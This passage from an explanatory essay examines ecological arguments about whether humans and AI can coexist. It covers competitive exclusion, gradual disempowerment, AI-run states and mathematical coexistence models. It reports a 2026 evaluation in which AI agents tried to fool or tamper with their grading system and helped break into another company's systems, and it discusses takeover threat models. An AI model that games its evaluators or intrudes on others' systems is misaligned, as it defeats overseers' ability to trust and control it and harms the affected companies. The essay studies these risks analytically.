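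The conclusion also cannot be more probable than the four premises together. If each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent. This figure does not estimate the overall danger from AI, which could also harm or displace people in ways that do not involve competitive exclusion.

### Displacement without competitive exclusion

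An AI system could eliminate people without sharing a limiting factor with them, just as the virus that grey squirrels carry can kill red squirrels whatever the two species eat. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that chimpanzees never switched humanity off because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI could do this much better. His argument depends on the AI's goals and abilities, not on whether its niche overlaps with ours.

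Researchers can gather evidence about AI behaviour directly. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is evidence that AI agents may act against people's wishes, but it is little evidence about whether humans and AI could coexist on limited resources.

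People could also lose their influence without dying or losing a war with machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises an argument about "gradual disempowerment" by David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Businesses may find it hard to justify hiring people if AI does the work better, and the same could happen in decision-making, art and companionship. Duvenaud recommends tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people organise, and learning how to steer civilisation.

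Competition between countries could threaten people even if humans and AIs did not compete. The Scientific American opinion piece *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, and the other puts more resources into growth. If their economies start equal and grow by 4 and 5 percent a year, the second will be about 2.6 times as large as the first after a century. The second might then conquer the first and eventually dispense with its own people.

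This resembles Hardin's bank, but the competitors are states, and the people are an expense that one of them can cut. The two states could still coexist, since a bigger economy does not automatically eliminate a smaller one. They might be unable to conquer each other, or might agree on a minimum each must spend on its citizens.

The main model in Lo and Zhao does not use the principle either. Helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, selfish activity makes it shrink, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. The share of activity that must be helpful for humans to survive is

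$$f_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_- - \gamma/\Lambda}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which humans would grow without AI, $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the strengths of the benefit and the harm, and $\Lambda$ is the limit of AI's influence. If $\Lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.01$, and $\beta_+=\beta_-=0.05$, the required share is 0.4. If AI can outgrow humans without their help, both populations grow when more than 40 percent of AI activity is helpful, and humans die out when less is.

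The model lets both populations grow without limit, so they do not compete for a bounded supply. It also does not assume that AI wins. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical settings and starting numbers, humans secured lasting growth within ten generations in 52 percent. Outcomes varied because chance failures struck many AI systems at once. But the model does assume that selfish AI activity harms humans. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they specify this effect instead of deriving it from how an economy produces and divides resources. Someone would have to measure the harm before using the model to predict anything about real people.

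### Will humans find their own niche?

Arguments that people will survive alongside AI can be circular too. If people do survive, someone can always call whatever they are doing their niche. To predict survival, an optimist has to name the niche beforehand and explain why AI will not take it over. Hardin noticed a similar habit in discussions of international trade, where people assumed that a "rapid and endless multiplication" of niches could postpone exclusion indefinitely.

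Studies have already tested some of the proposed niches. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Duvenaud cites studies in which AI doctors received higher ratings than human doctors for bedside manner. This doesn't show that patients want to give up human doctors, but it counts against the prediction that they would always prefer a human's bedside manner. An optimist who made that prediction and then names another human speciality, and another after that, is doing what Hardin's imaginary ecologist did when he kept looking for a hidden difference.

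An article in Scientific American suggests that humans might keep a niche because new forms of life do not always eliminate old ones. Bacteria survived after animals and plants evolved, and some came to live inside animals. The article also notes that humans need oxygen and organic food, while machines do not. But this difference protects people only if producing their food does not require anything machines also need, such as land that could be used for either a wheat field or a solar farm.

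Trees cannot live above a certain height on a mountain, so grasses grow there without being shaded out. Bardi expects a similar "treeline" to separate the human niche from that of AIs. Solar panels work best in deserts, and roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but reasonably good for people. Space would suit AIs even better than deserts, because a square metre there receives 1,360 watts of sunlight continuously, while the best places on Earth average about 200.

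Bardi names the boundary before anyone knows whether humans will survive, so others can check his reasoning. However, his comparison with trees has a weakness, because trees cannot grow above the treeline, while solar panels still work in cloudy places, only less well. Bardi concedes that AIs could cover those places too, and relies on their preferring to invest in space. That preference depends on whether a panel in orbit produces enough extra power to justify the cost of launching and maintaining it, which engineers can estimate. His outlook for humans is also less comforting than "coexistence" suggests, since he expects a smaller population with few minerals left and possibly a purely agricultural society.

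Another reassurance comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that the desire to dominate is typical of organisms that evolved by competing for resources. On this view, AI should tend to please its users instead of trying to control them, because people select it for usefulness. This is a reasonable point against anyone who assumes that AI will share human ambitions. But exclusion doesn't require ambition, since algae exclude each other without it, and Hendrycks argues that systems which only appear useful may also spread. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool their grading system are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

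A mathematical argument for coexistence can also build in its conclusion. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) presents a result in which strengthening the reciprocal ties between humans and AI leaves both better off. A stripped-down version has two equations:

$$x=1+wy,\qquad y=1+wx.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the levels at which humans and AI settle, and $w$ is how much each helps the other. When $w$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, both levels rise from 1.25 to 2. But the result assumes that $w$ is not negative, so neither side can harm the other. With $w=-0.2$, each would settle at about 0.83, less than the 1 it would reach alone. The theorem shows that mutual help is good for both sides, but it doesn't show that humans and AI will help each other. Elsewhere, though, the paper predicts that too little governance could permit domination or collapse.

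A company that replaces its workers with AI saves all of their wages and loses only the small part of those wages that they spent on its products. Each company can therefore have a reason to automate even if all of them would lose customers as a result. This weakens the economic argument, which some people find reassuring, that companies cannot replace all their workers because nobody would be left to buy the products. Moravec's robotic industries could also sell to one another.

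The fullest ecological case against displacement is a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by four AI researchers. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that one species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI currently does none of these. It cannot maintain itself without people, who supply its energy, chips and networks. The researchers therefore think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is much more likely to evolve than competition.

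They also reject the idea that the more intelligent species naturally wins. In the Late Devonian, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have contributed to a mass extinction that killed many animals more intelligent than plants. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as the only thing that matters, but the example is less reassuring about AI, because it shows that a species can destroy others without being intelligent or meaning to. Humans have also driven many species to extinction, and their intelligence greatly helped them do so.

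Something that depends on people can still compete with them. Wheat depends on farmers, who have cleared enormous areas of wild grassland to grow it. AI could likewise depend on the companies that build data centres while taking land or electricity from other people. But wheat could not survive without farmers, and Lo and Zhao reach a similar result for AI. In their model, AI systems that cannot recover from failures without human help cannot drive the human population to zero. As people become scarcer, they repair fewer systems, and the shrinking AI population does less harm.

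That protection depends on AI remaining unable to repair itself. A system that needs fewer people is cheaper and can respond faster, so companies and governments have reason to automate repairs. Richards and colleagues accept that full automation would change their conclusion. They say it would have to cover mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the logistics that connect them. In 2023 they thought this was unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing more slowly than AI. Their forecast may be wrong, but anyone can test it by counting how many people each of these industries still needs.
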